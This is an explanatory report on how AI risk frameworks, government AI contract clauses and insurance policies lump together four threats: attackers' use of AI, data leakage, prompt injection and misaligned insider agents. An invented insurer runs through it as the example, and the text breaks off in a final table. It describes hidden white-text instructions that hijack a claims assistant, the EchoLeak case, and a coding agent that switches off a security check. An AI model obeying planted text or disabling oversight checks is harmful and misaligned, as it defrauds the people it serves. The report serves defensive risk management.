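Chloe Autio, who worked on the profile, said the team had carefully differentiated the risks to avoid overlap, though many are related, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Says Risk Management is Central to Generative AI Adoption*. In the same article, Martin Stanley, who also worked on the profile, warned that attackers are using generative AI to speed up their work. The examples that follow are data leakage, model inversion and social engineering. Leakage often needs no attacker, model inversion is an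 attack on an AI system, and attackers can use AI for social engineering. A short news story needn't provide a taxonomy, but many managers learn about AI risk from stories like this one.

NIST is revising the general framework behind the profile, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*, which lists no replacement for the profile itself. The revision will probably not separate the threats. The changes announced for NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) follow a July 2025 plan in which the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Elsewhere at NIST, there is more interest in sorting the threats. NIST reports that people at a January 2026 workshop raised the need for a consistent AI taxonomy. The draft discussed there, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, already separates attackers' AI from the organisation's own.

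### OWASP's two lists

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, has one list for applications built on LLMs and another for agents. OWASP (2026) released the latest LLM list in August, for developers, architects, security teams and heads of security. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
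3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The top three are different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is a method of attack, disclosure is a loss, and excessive agency is a weakness. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* summarises excessive agency as a model having more permission, autonomy or functionality than its task requires. One incident can easily involve all three. In the EchoLeak attack, for example, planted text caused a disclosure that Copilot's access to company files made possible.

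OWASP's definitions are also broader or narrower than the four threats. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. An employee whose oddly worded request confuses the claims assistant could therefore fall under the same entry as the claimant with the white text. Disclosure typically means that people accidentally enter sensitive data that the system later exposes to other users. That covers part of leakage, but not the adjuster's paste, which disclosed data before the model produced any output.

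OWASP's "excessive agency" category merges the most threats. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a model. An unexpected output might come from an insider agent, an ambiguous one from an unclear instruction, and a manipulated one from an attacker. OWASP advises giving the agent fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions. This is good advice whatever the cause, so merging the threats does no harm to a developer deciding what an agent should be able to do. The merged category is less useful to an investigator, who has to decide whether to look for planted text.

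The agent list, which OWASP (2025) launched in December with real incidents attached to the entries, separates these causes better. Agent Goal Hijack covers outsiders who redirect an agent, with EchoLeak as the example. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic*, a set of notes on the list, summarises Rogue Agents as loss of control, or emergent unsafe behaviour that takes the agent outside its guardrails or design. The claims assistant that obeyed the white text would therefore fall under Agent Goal Hijack, and the coding agent that switched off the security check would fall under Rogue Agents.

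The Tool Misuse entry is less clear. It covers agents that use legitimate tools destructively, whether because of a planted instruction or their own poor judgement. The list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Like least privilege, this limits the damage from both causes.

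Neither list has an entry for the cloned voice. The omission is reasonable, because both lists cover applications that an organisation builds or runs, but a firm makes a mistake if it uses either one as its full inventory of AI threats.

### MITRE ATLAS and the comparison

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It therefore suits prompt injection well but has no natural place for an agent that misbehaves without being attacked. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend ATLAS and OWASP's work for threat-modelling agents, but note that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 LLM list focus on the vulnerabilities of language models.

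| Framework | AI as attacker's tool | Leakage | Prompt injection | Insider agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Part of Information Security, with impersonation under Information Integrity | Data Privacy, or Intellectual Property for trade secrets | Part of Information Security | No heading |
| OWASP's LLM list | No entry | Sensitive Information Disclosure, in part | Prompt Injection, with its effects under other entries | Excessive Agency, shared with manipulated agents |
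| OWASP's agent list | No entry | No entry of its own | Agent Goal Hijack | Rogue Agents, and sometimes Tool Misuse |
| MITRE ATLAS | Not its main subject | Mainly where an attacker extracts the data | A good fit | No natural place |
| The six agencies' guidance on agents | Outside its scope | Only leaks through agents and their tools | Mainly Behaviour | Mainly Behaviour |

No framework in the table gives each of the four threats its own heading. A firm could cover all four by taking leakage and attackers' use of AI from NIST's profile and the other two from OWASP's agent list, but it would first have to split NIST's Information Security row.

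### The agencies' five categories

The six agencies' guidance from May 2026 sorts the risks of agents into five categories. The right-hand column below shows the most obvious place to address each one, judging from the practices the agencies recommend.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example | Where to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone steals its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings | Permissions and credentials |
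| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure | A support agent relies on a permission check made at start-up | Checks on each request, and barriers between agents |
| Behaviour | An agent acts unexpectedly or someone exploits it | An agent disables security updates to keep a system running | Training, testing and human approval |
| Structural | A failure spreads between agents, tools and data | One agent invents a fact and the next accepts it | Approved tools, and isolation |
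| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment | Logs and named owners |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's "behaviour" category merges two of the four threats. It includes agents that find a loophole in their goals, misread an instruction or deceive people, followed by agents that attackers manipulate through planted text. The list ends with the remark that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat. A reader could reasonably conclude that misaligned and hijacked agents are one problem.

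The agencies' own recommendations suggest that specification gaming and malicious instructions need different controls. They advise developers to use reward modelling and adversarial testing to detect specification gaming, in which a model meets its target while defeating the target's purpose, and prompt injection filters to detect malicious instructions. A filter won't stop an agent from disabling updates to reduce restarts, yet an entry that reads "behaviour risk: controlled" could mean that a firm has used either control.

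The categories overlap elsewhere too. The agencies explain the confused deputy under Privilege, but their main example for Behaviour, the agent that cleaned up the firewall logs, is also a confused deputy. Their example under Design and configuration is a support agent that fails because an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component and the agent still relies on old permissions. That example closely resembles the purchasing agent example under Privilege. Third-party components also appear again under Structural.

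The agencies and OWASP also use "rogue agents" differently. The agencies mean compromised agents that spread false information and exploit the trust of others, while OWASP's list uses the term for agents that escape control or develop unsafe behaviour. A security team that follows the agencies' advice to consult OWASP could use the term in both senses, and would need to agree on one before deciding whether to look for an attacker.

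The best defence of the five categories is that they sort risks by where to act. If the payments agent can approve too much, the insurer should lower the limit, whether the first bad payment will come from white text or from the agent's own mistake. Nobody knows which it will be before an incident, and the logs may not show which it was afterwards. The agencies warn that when several agents share a decision, fragmented logs and opaque reasoning can make it hard to tell which part caused an error. An organisation that sorted risks only by cause couldn't classify such an error.

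This defence works well for Privilege, Design and configuration, and Structural. It is weaker for Behaviour, because where to act depends on the cause. Training a model not to exploit loopholes is mostly its developer's job, and the agencies direct that advice to developers and vendors. The insurer, as a buyer, can ask its supplier for test results or switch models. The insurer can do more about planted text, because it can change what the claims assistant may do while a stranger's email is in its prompt.

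### STRIDE

Frameworks list risks, while a threat-modelling method gives a team a procedure for finding them in a particular system. Microsoft's STRIDE method is named after six classes of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

A team using STRIDE draws a diagram of the system with four kinds of element: outside people or systems, processes, data stores, and the data flows between them. In the insurer's case, the claimant is outside, the email is a flow, the claims assistant is a process and the claim record is in a store. The team then asks which of the six classes of threat could affect each element.

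STRIDE sorts threats by what they do to a system, so it groups threats that have different causes. The white text would count as tampering, since it changes the claim record, or as elevation of privilege, since the claimant's words take effect with the assistant's permissions. EchoLeak and the adjuster's paste would both count as information disclosure. This grouping is acceptable in a tool for finding threats, as long as somebody sorts the results by cause afterwards. The coding agent is harder to classify, because switching off a security check could count as tampering only if the team thinks of its own software as the tamperer.

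Researchers have adapted STRIDE for AI. One variant, STRIDE-AI, adds the data, training and deployed parts of a machine-learning system to the diagram so that analysts can consider how each could lose properties such as integrity or confidentiality. Other methods add prompts and ready-made models. It is unclear whether these additions reveal every threat that matters.

### Three methods and one firm's email system

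Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tested this at a small or medium-sized firm. In June 2025 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, for methods that start from a system's architecture and consider threats relevant to generative AI. They found 337 papers, narrowed them to 137 based on titles and abstracts, and kept eight after reading the full texts. Four of the eight dealt with generative AI and four with older machine-learning systems.

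They wanted methods that were designed for generative AI and had already been through a case study, but had to relax the second requirement to get three:

- AIaaS, which stands for AI-as-a-Service, groups what needs protecting into data, model, environment and process, and gives STRIDE-based threats and possible countermeasures for each.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
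- ThreatFinderAI is the only one with its own software. It adds AI parts such as prompts to the diagram, and draws threats from sources that include MITRE ATLAS.

The firm's system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, and writes market reports tailored to each customer. The full diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied the methods to the four AI-supported processes, then compared the threats they found with OWASP's 2025 LLM list.

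One of the ten OWASP categories did not apply to the system. All three methods identified sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption, in which an attacker overloads the system or runs up costs. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI also identified prompt injection, in all four processes. AIaaS missed it, even though the system's main function is to read text from outsiders. None of the methods identified the other five applicable categories: supply chain vulnerabilities, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and misinformation.

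The AIaaS result depends partly on labelling. AIaaS includes "evasion", which is similar to prompt injection because someone manipulates outside input to change how a model behaves. The researchers left a category blank when the match wasn't clear, and another team might have given AIaaS some credit. Even so, a developer who saw only the word "evasion" might not think of a prompt injection hidden in a PDF.

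The gap on excessive agency matters more for insider agents because excessive agency is the closest of OWASP's 2025 categories to that threat. The three methods mainly prompt a team to consider what someone could do to the data, the model or the input. They are much less likely to prompt it to consider what the software might do by itself. A system that reads emails and writes reports may also have fewer chances to do damage than a coding agent, but the researchers did not mark the category as inapplicable. OWASP has since moved excessive agency from sixth place to third.

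Seven members of the firm's development team then read a summary of the results and rated their agreement with seven statements about each method on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average on every statement. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve how people and technology interact, which fits the gap on excessive agency. One participant called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". Participants also asked for templates, short training sessions and a link to their existing ticketing system, so a method that finds more threats may not get used if it creates a lot of extra work.

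The researchers present their study of one system at one firm as exploratory. They did the matching to OWASP's categories themselves and had no independent list of the system's actual flaws, so the results show which kinds of threat each method identifies but not how many real weaknesses it finds. The seven practitioners judged the methods from a report without using them. All eight papers in the final selection date from 2020 to 2024, before agents were common in offices, and newer methods may do better. The study is good evidence that an "AI-aware" method can miss an important AI threat, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

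The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend another approach, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which may suit insider agents better. Analysts use it to study how the parts of a system, including its people, interact, and can cover safety and security at the same time. They can therefore start with a harmful action, such as releasing a website without its security check, and work out how it could happen with or without an attacker. The agencies give no results comparing STPA with STRIDE, so their recommendation is a reason to try it on an agent but not yet to replace other methods.

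### Developers' lists in buyers' hands

Much of the merging makes sense for a model developer. A company that trains language models can address both parts of NIST's Information Security risk by teaching a model to refuse requests from hackers and to ignore planted text, and the same people might well do both. The insurer, however, buys its models, so one department has to protect its claims assistant while another has to stop fraudulent payments.

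The small firm in the study had a similar problem. ADMIn scored lower than the other two methods on several points, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest this is partly because one of its three main targets is the model. The firm used an outside provider's model, so that part of the method had limited relevance.

It is reasonable for buyers to read these lists, since OWASP includes heads of security among its intended readers. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new LLM list in its first 48 hours. But a list of flaws in LLM applications covers what could go wrong with a product, which is a developer's concern, and buyers also need to know what could go wrong without the product. The agencies deal with this fairly well by stating at the start of each set of recommendations whether it is mainly for developers, vendors or operators.

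### Outcomes read as causes

The threats also get merged because readers expect a numbered list to contain things of one kind. NIST explains that it labelled each of its twelve risks by outcome, object or source, so they were never meant to be separate causes. An email with planted text that steals health records belongs under both Data Privacy and Information Security, but a manager who sees only the first heading may treat the attack as leakage.

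Treating outcomes as causes can also distort incident counts. OWASP ranks prompt injection first because practitioners consider it the biggest risk, but on recorded incidents alone it would not make the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible but would be hard to disprove. Labels could also account for some of the difference. EchoLeak, a prompt injection, is officially labelled information disclosure, so a count by label would add it to the second entry on OWASP's list instead of the first. The number of other injections labelled by their outcome is unknown.

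Translating one framework into another can merge threats that the original kept apart. OWASP maps its LLM list to NIST's work, ATLAS and its own agent list, which saves time for firms that must report under several frameworks. Suppose the insurer's security team tests the claims assistant thoroughly and records the result under prompt injection. The risk department then reports it to the board under NIST's heading Information Security, which also includes phishing. The board sees a good score for Information Security even if nobody has checked whether the finance clerks call a garage to confirm before they change its bank details.

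## Where purchasing, contracts and insurance merge the threats

A firm usually approves an AI product once, based largely on what the seller has written about it, and the approval then appears to cover "AI risk" in general. But the seller can fully account for only part of that risk. The rest depends on what the buyer connects the product to and allows it to do.

### What a seller can answer for

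In a typical purchase, the buyer sends the seller a questionnaire about security and privacy. Lawyers then negotiate a contract that turns some of the answers into promises. A manager or committee approves the purchase, and somebody reviews it when the contract comes up for renewal.

Suppose the insurer bought its claims assistant this way. The committee approved the purchase before the insurer's own staff connected the assistant to the claims inbox and let it write to claim records. The seller may have described the product accurately, but the white-text payment depended on those later decisions.

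| Threat | What the seller can answer for | What depends on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| AI as attacker's tool | How it protects the buyer's account and keys | Whether finance confirms new bank details by phone, and how fast IT installs patches |
| Leakage | How long it keeps text, whether it trains on it, and who else receives it | Which accounts staff use, and which folders the product can search |
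| Prompt injection | Test results, and any limits on actions that work outside the model | Whether strangers' text reaches the product, and what it can change afterwards |
| Insider agent | Test results, logs and a way to stop the agent | The agent's permissions, and which actions need a person's approval |

The seller's promises matter least for voice cloning and most for leakage, because the seller holds the text and decides what happens to it.

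A regulator may hold the buyer responsible in any case. In October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines that hold financial institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). An insurer supervised by MAS could not use the seller's questionnaire to excuse a bad payment. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

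### From safeguarding systems to safeguarding data

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies buy from, drafted a standard AI clause, 552.239-7001, in March 2026 under the title *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. In June it published a revision, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", and asked for comments by 3 August.

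Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a law firm alert, suggests that the new title's apparent shift from protecting systems to protecting data may be only branding, because many provisions still imposed control over the system itself. The March draft also contained very little on prompt injection or agents' permissions for GSA to drop.

| Subject | March draft | June draft |
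|---|---|---|
| Data use | No training or improving AI models with government data, and no use of it for marketing or business decisions | The same, plus no selling the data or passing it to unauthorised parties |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident, with daily updates | Within 72 hours, with daily updates |
| Injected instructions | No specific term, though the government may run its own safety tests | No specific term in the law firms' accounts, and the testing right remains |
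| Agents' permissions | No limits, but the system must summarise its intermediate steps | No limits in the law firms' accounts, and the summaries remain |

The June column relies on Venable and on comparisons of the drafts by two other law firms: *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) and *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

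An agency could still have relied on some general terms in the March draft to address prompt injection. The draft required contractors to take reasonable measures to protect government data from "unauthorized alteration", and a false "damage verified" in a claim record might count as such an alteration. A lawyer could argue that a contractor with no defence against planted text had breached that duty. But the draft set no standard for such a defence, so the argument would probably come after a loss.

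The draft defined government data to include any document submitted to the system on the government's behalf. If an agency's assistant read a stranger's email, the email would probably become government data, including any text hidden in white. The contractor would then have to keep the email confidential and separate from other customers' data, but would have no specific duty to stop the assistant from following instructions in it.

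GSA's June draft barred contractors from deliberately introducing partisan or ideological judgments through system prompts or the reference material a model retrieves, so GSA knew that text supplied to a model can change its behaviour. An attacker can also plant instructions in that reference material, but the contract term covered only political slant that a contractor introduced.

The March draft also gave agencies the right to integrate the AI with government systems, and the June draft kept a version of that right. But the March draft did not require anyone to limit the access that came with integration. Its closest thing to a control on AI agents was a duty to give the government a means of oversight, intervention and traceability.

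### Incidents and missing evidence

The March draft took its definition of an incident from a federal law. The definition covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and systems, as well as violations of security policy. It is broad enough to include a hijacked assistant that alters records, and probably a coding agent that switches off a security check.

The law firms differ on the June version's reporting requirement. Pullin and colleagues call it unchanged, while Venable says it applies to incidents that affect the handling of government data. On Venable's reading, an agency might not hear about a weekend without a security check unless the lapse affected how government data was handled.

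One of the June draft's privacy measures could also have made injections harder to investigate. Letson and colleagues list audit logs that track processing "without capturing or displaying actual government data". This is a sensible way to keep a contractor's staff from reading an agency's files, but an investigator looking for planted instructions needs the text the model read. A log without content would show only that the assistant had read an email and then changed a record. The agency could still recover the email from its own mailbox if the log identified it, which is a good reason to ask for logs that record each document's source even if they omit its contents.

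### The clause in force

GSA issued the clause at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes the rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

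GSA changed the clause's coverage in ways that affect the four threats. The June draft excluded language models embedded in common products such as word processors, which might have left out the kind of office assistant that EchoLeak exploited. The adopted clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. It also names agentic systems, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

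The other change narrows the clause so that it generally doesn't apply when a contractor uses AI only internally and doesn't deliver the tool to the government or give the government access to it. If a consultant pasted an agency's report into the consultant's own chatbot, the clause might not apply, even though this would be a textbook case of leakage. Other contract terms on confidential information may still cover it. An agency that treated the AI clause as its whole policy on data and AI would miss this kind of leak.

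For agents, the adopted clause described in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) requires a summary of recorded actions, retrieval sources and any access by human reviewers. The summary must be available through a documented interface with an audit trail, but only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. The clause includes a warning that the summary is not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning. An investigator could use the summary to establish which document came before a harmful action, but it would be weaker evidence of whether the agent had misunderstood or ignored an instruction.

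The most useful term against injection may be the government's right to run automated tests on the system as agency staff use it. The subjects listed for testing include safety and any other factors the government chooses, so an agency could test how the system handles planted instructions, but it would have to decide to do so and write the tests.

The contractor must also provide guidance and documentation where compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed. This is helpful because the same product can meet the clause in one set-up and fail it in another.

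### The case for a narrow data clause

GSA's focus on data is reasonable. A seller controls whether it trains on a customer's text, how long it keeps the text and who can read it, so it can keep promises about them. Nobody can honestly promise that a model will never follow planted instructions, and a contract that required that promise would favour sellers who didn't understand the problem or didn't mind breaking their word.

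Permissions are also hard to set in a government-wide clause. A chatbot that drafts press releases and an agent that approves benefits need very different limits, and only the agency using them knows what each has to do. Those limits fit better in the order for each system.

Suppliers also make a fairness argument. In comments that Will quotes, Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." A company that publishes a model and never sees an agency's files has no government data to protect or delete. GSA moved towards this view by applying the adopted clause only to subcontractors that handle government data.

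Broad terms can also drive suppliers away. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement specialist at George Washington University, described a tension between protecting sensitive information and avoiding terms that deter vendors or harm the product. The March draft barred AI systems from refusing to produce output on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies, which could have caused difficulty for a contractor whose safeguards rejected a suspicious request. Pullin and colleagues write that GSA removed this term in June, but Letson and colleagues list it among the terms that stayed.

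The arguments for a narrow clause are good, but they depend on the buyer dealing with the other threats elsewhere. An agency can comply with every data term and still let an assistant change bank details after reading a stranger's email. The June title reflects the clause's narrow scope more accurately than the other title. A manager who saw "Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems" on a signed contract could easily assume that somebody had considered hijacking.

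### Promises about training

A bare promise not to train on customer data can leave gaps, and the GSA clause has useful wording for closing them. The March draft covered fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and any other improvement of a model, including models run by third parties. It also barred contractors from using feedback to improve the system if the feedback contained government data. When an employee clicks a button to flag a bad answer, the feedback may include the conversation. The insurer's adjusters might flag a poor summary of a medical report without realising that they had also sent the medical report for another purpose.

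Usage records can also reveal an organisation's activities. The adopted clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works or support a significant inference about its non-public activities. In the insurer's case, a supplier might see hundreds of questions about one repair garage and guess that the garage was under investigation, without reading any customer's file.

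Deletion should cover more than uploaded documents. The adopted clause requires contractors to delete fine-tuned model weights, indexes, caches and embeddings (numerical versions of text used to search by meaning) when a contract ends. Zava recommends asking for the format of the deletion record before signing and checking that it covers all of these. This is worthwhile because a buyer can't easily inspect a supplier's servers afterwards.

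### Sorting a questionnaire

Many buyers use a standard questionnaire. Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for supplier-risk managers, publishes the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance has an AI version of its cloud questionnaire, and universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). A standard form saves sellers from answering hundreds of different ones and lets buyers compare the replies.

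A buyer can sort the AI questions in any of these by asking which threat would become more likely or more harmful if the true answer were bad. "Do you train on our data?" belongs under leakage. "Can we switch off individual tools?" belongs under both prompt injection and insider agents, because fewer tools would limit the damage from either. "Do you have an AI ethics policy?" may not belong under any of the four.

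It also helps to mark who can answer each question. A seller can confirm that its product supports human approval of payments, but only the buyer knows whether anyone has turned the feature on. If the insurer found 30 questions on leakage and one on injection, a score of 95% could include a complete failure on injection. A separate result for each threat would reveal that failure and show the purchasing team which questions to send to its own IT department.

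### What "yes" can mean

"Do you protect against prompt injection?" is a poor question because sellers with very different defences can all truthfully answer yes. The product may have a filter that looks for suspicious phrases. Its instructions may tell the model to ignore commands in documents. The seller may rely on training by the model's developer, or it may have restricted what the assistant can do. Restricting the assistant usually protects the buyer much more than the other defences if an injection succeeds.

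A buyer who gets a yes learns only that the seller has heard of the problem and claims to have done something about it. The buyer still doesn't know how often attacks succeed, whether the test involved an attacker who learned from failures, or what happens in the buyer's own set-up. Some published defences were reported to have near-zero attack success rates, then failed against attacks adapted to them.

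The insurer would learn more by asking for these:

1. A list of the places from which outside text can enter the prompt, including attachments, web pages and the assistant's memory.
2. Results for indirect attacks, with the model version, the number of attempts allowed and the definition of success.
3. The actions still available to the assistant while it is handling a stranger's text, and the software that enforces the limits.
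4. A log from a test attack that identifies the document the assistant read and each action it then attempted.
5. Permission to repeat the test in the insurer's own configuration.

The insurer could run a simple version of this test before approving the purchase. It would create a dummy claim, send 50 emails with different hidden instructions to change the bank account, and check the claim record after each email. Reading the assistant's replies would not be enough, since an assistant can write a sensible reply and still change the record.

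If 50 independent examples of the attacks the insurer expects all failed, the true success rate could still be around 6%, and a determined attacker might do better than the insurer's testers. A second check, which gives a firmer result, is for a tester to log in with the assistant's own account and try to change the bank details directly. If the database blocks the change, no hidden text can make the assistant do it through that account.

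### Renewal

A product can change a good deal between approval and renewal. The seller may replace the model, and the buyer may connect another mailbox or give the assistant a new tool. A reviewer who asks only whether the seller's certificates are up to date will miss these changes.

The adopted GSA clause covers the seller's changes. Contractors must use reasonable efforts to give agencies access to a replacement model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is a minor one. If they identify a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or degrades its performance, they must report it within seven days. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice may arrive after the change is in use.

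A seller may not control the schedule either. In Zava's example, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a Claude model on 30 November, giving 61 days' notice. A company that bought an assistant built on that model would depend on its seller to pass the notice on. The GSA clause gives the contractor five business days to do so, which leaves less time for testing.

Zava would use the window to compare failed tasks, speed and cost. The insurer should also repeat its 50-email test, because a new model may handle planted text better or worse than the old one. It also needs to review its own changes separately, since the seller's notices won't cover the mailbox it connected in March.

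### Exclusions for generative AI

The invented insurer also buys insurance for its own business, and since late 2025 some companies that sell business insurance have moved to exclude AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. A narrower one applies only to personal and advertising injury.

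W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. The exclusion removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

These exclusions classify losses by the technology involved. Suppose the insurer's claims assistant emails 200 customers to say that a repair garage is dishonest, and the garage sues for defamation. White text from a rival garage may have caused the emails, or the assistant may have drawn a bad conclusion on its own. The insurer would need different controls in each case, but Verisk's exclusion could remove cover in both, because generative AI produced the statement. If a clerk had written the same email unaided, the exclusion would not apply.

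An exclusion of this kind makes sense for the company selling the policy, which can't easily estimate how often a customer's assistant will defame somebody. One popular model could also cause similar claims at many customers at once. For the buyer, though, the exclusion is irrelevant to most of the incidents in the insurer's bad month. General liability policies don't normally cover money stolen from the policyholder, with or without AI. A manager who reads that insurers are excluding AI could wrongly conclude that the cloned-voice theft is now uninsured, when any cover for it would be under a different policy.

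### One lost payment

Stolen money usually comes under a crime policy, and whether the policy pays can depend on the cause of the loss. Suppose £90,000 that the insurer owes a garage goes to the wrong bank account. The amount is the same in every row below, but actual cover would depend on the policy's wording.

| Cause | Where the insurer might claim | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice persuades a clerk to change the garage's bank details | Crime policy, under cover for staff who are tricked into paying | Whether the clerk made the check that the policy requires |
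| White text makes the claims assistant change them | Crime policy, under computer fraud | Whether an email that the assistant was supposed to read counts as unauthorised access |
| The claims assistant confuses two garages, with nobody steering it | Possibly none | Whether any policy covers the mistake, since nobody committed fraud |
| A thief steals the garage's details from a chatbot provider and poses as the garage | Crime policy for the money, cyber policy for the costs of the data breach | Which event caused which part of the loss |

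Courts were deciding similar disputes before generative AI. In 2016 a US appeals court ruled against Apache, an oil company whose staff had changed a supplier's bank details after a fraudulent phone call and email. The court thought the email was incidental, so it held that the loss was not computer fraud under the policy. In 2018 another appeals court ruled for Medidata, a software company whose staff had sent money after receiving emails with a forged sender. It held that the loss was computer fraud because the forgery had manipulated the company's email system. Both companies lost money to someone impersonating a person they trusted, but the courts differed on how far a computer had caused the loss.

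The white-text payment has features of both cases. The claimant sent an ordinary email to an address meant for claimants, which would help the company refusing to pay. But the hidden text made a program alter a record without a clerk deciding to, which looks more like computer fraud than either earlier case does.

If the crime policy also excluded any loss arising from AI, the insurer could lose cover for the cloned-voice theft as well, even though its own AI had no part in it. Giving up its chatbots and agents would not restore the cover. Before renewing such a policy, the insurer should ask whether the exclusion applies to its own AI, AI used by criminals, or both.

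In its first report of a loss, the insurer should give the facts it has, such as who changed the bank details and what the assistant had read beforehand, and keep the logs that support them. The label "AI fraud" could describe either of the first two rows, and the claims assistant's unprompted mistake may not be fraud at all.

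## What separating the threats would change

The insurer's risk register has a single line for AI, which reads "Generative AI: high" and lists two controls, an acceptable-use policy on what staff may put into chatbots and DLP software to catch those who ignore it. Both mainly address leakage. The register has nothing else for a director who wants to know what the insurer is doing about cloned voices, white text or the coding agent.

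### One line becomes four

NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) builds a risk description from four parts: an asset, a threat to it, a weakness or other condition that makes the threat possible, and the consequence. "Generative AI" is a technology, which is none of these. A full description of the claims assistant's risk might be that a claimant hides an instruction in an email and the insurer pays a false claim, because the assistant reads strangers' messages and can edit claim records.

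Doing the same for each threat gives the insurer four lines.

| | AI as attacker's tool | Leakage | Prompt injection | Insider agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An outsider uses AI to deceive staff or break in | Staff or systems pass data to an AI service | An outsider plants text that the claims assistant obeys | An agent takes a harmful step that nobody asked for |
| Precondition | A phone call is enough to change bank details, or a system has an unpatched flaw | The provider keeps the text, or too many people can open a folder | The assistant reads strangers' text and can change records | The agent has permission to take the step |
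| Owner | Head of security, with finance running the payment checks | Data protection officer | Head of claims | Head of technology |
| Main control | Call-back checks and fast patching | Limits on what the provider keeps, DLP and correct folder permissions | No power to change records while handling a stranger's text | A separate account for each agent, with no power to switch off checks |
| Test | A tester phones finance and poses as a director | A tester pastes an invented medical report into the chatbot | A tester emails hidden instructions, then inspects the claim records | The agent has to finish a release on a copy of the website while a security check blocks it |
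| Contract term | Both sides confirm new bank details by phone | No training on the insurer's data, and prompt deletion | Tools that the insurer can switch off, and a right to test | A stop control, and logs that the agent can't edit |
| First step in an incident | Ask the bank to stop the payment, or lock the stolen account | Ask the provider to delete the text and say who could read it | Remove the assistant's power to change records, and keep the email | Suspend the agent's account and keep its log |

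The preconditions are probably the most useful row, because the insurer can change them. It can decide what the assistant may do after reading a stranger's message, even though it can't stop strangers from hiding white text on a white background. A change in a precondition is also a good reason to review a line. If someone connects the assistant to a second mailbox in March, the head of claims shouldn't wait for the annual review.

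The first steps differ enough between threats that a wrong label would delay the response. If the security team treated the white-text payment as leakage and called the chatbot provider, the assistant would keep reading claimants' emails. When nobody knows the cause yet, the insurer can hold the payment, suspend the agent's account and preserve the messages and logs, which would be sensible under any of the four labels.

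A table this size is too long for a board paper. NIST's December 2025 guidance on risk registers suggests keeping a separate "risk detail record" behind each entry, so that the register remains a summary. The board could see four short lines with their owners and ratings, and the people doing the work could use the detailed records.

### An invented year of losses

Suppose the insurer estimates what each threat will cost it in an average year. All the figures in this example are invented.

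| Threat | Expected yearly loss | After a chatbot ban that halves leakage |
|---|---|---|
| AI as attacker's tool | £2.0 million | £2.0 million |
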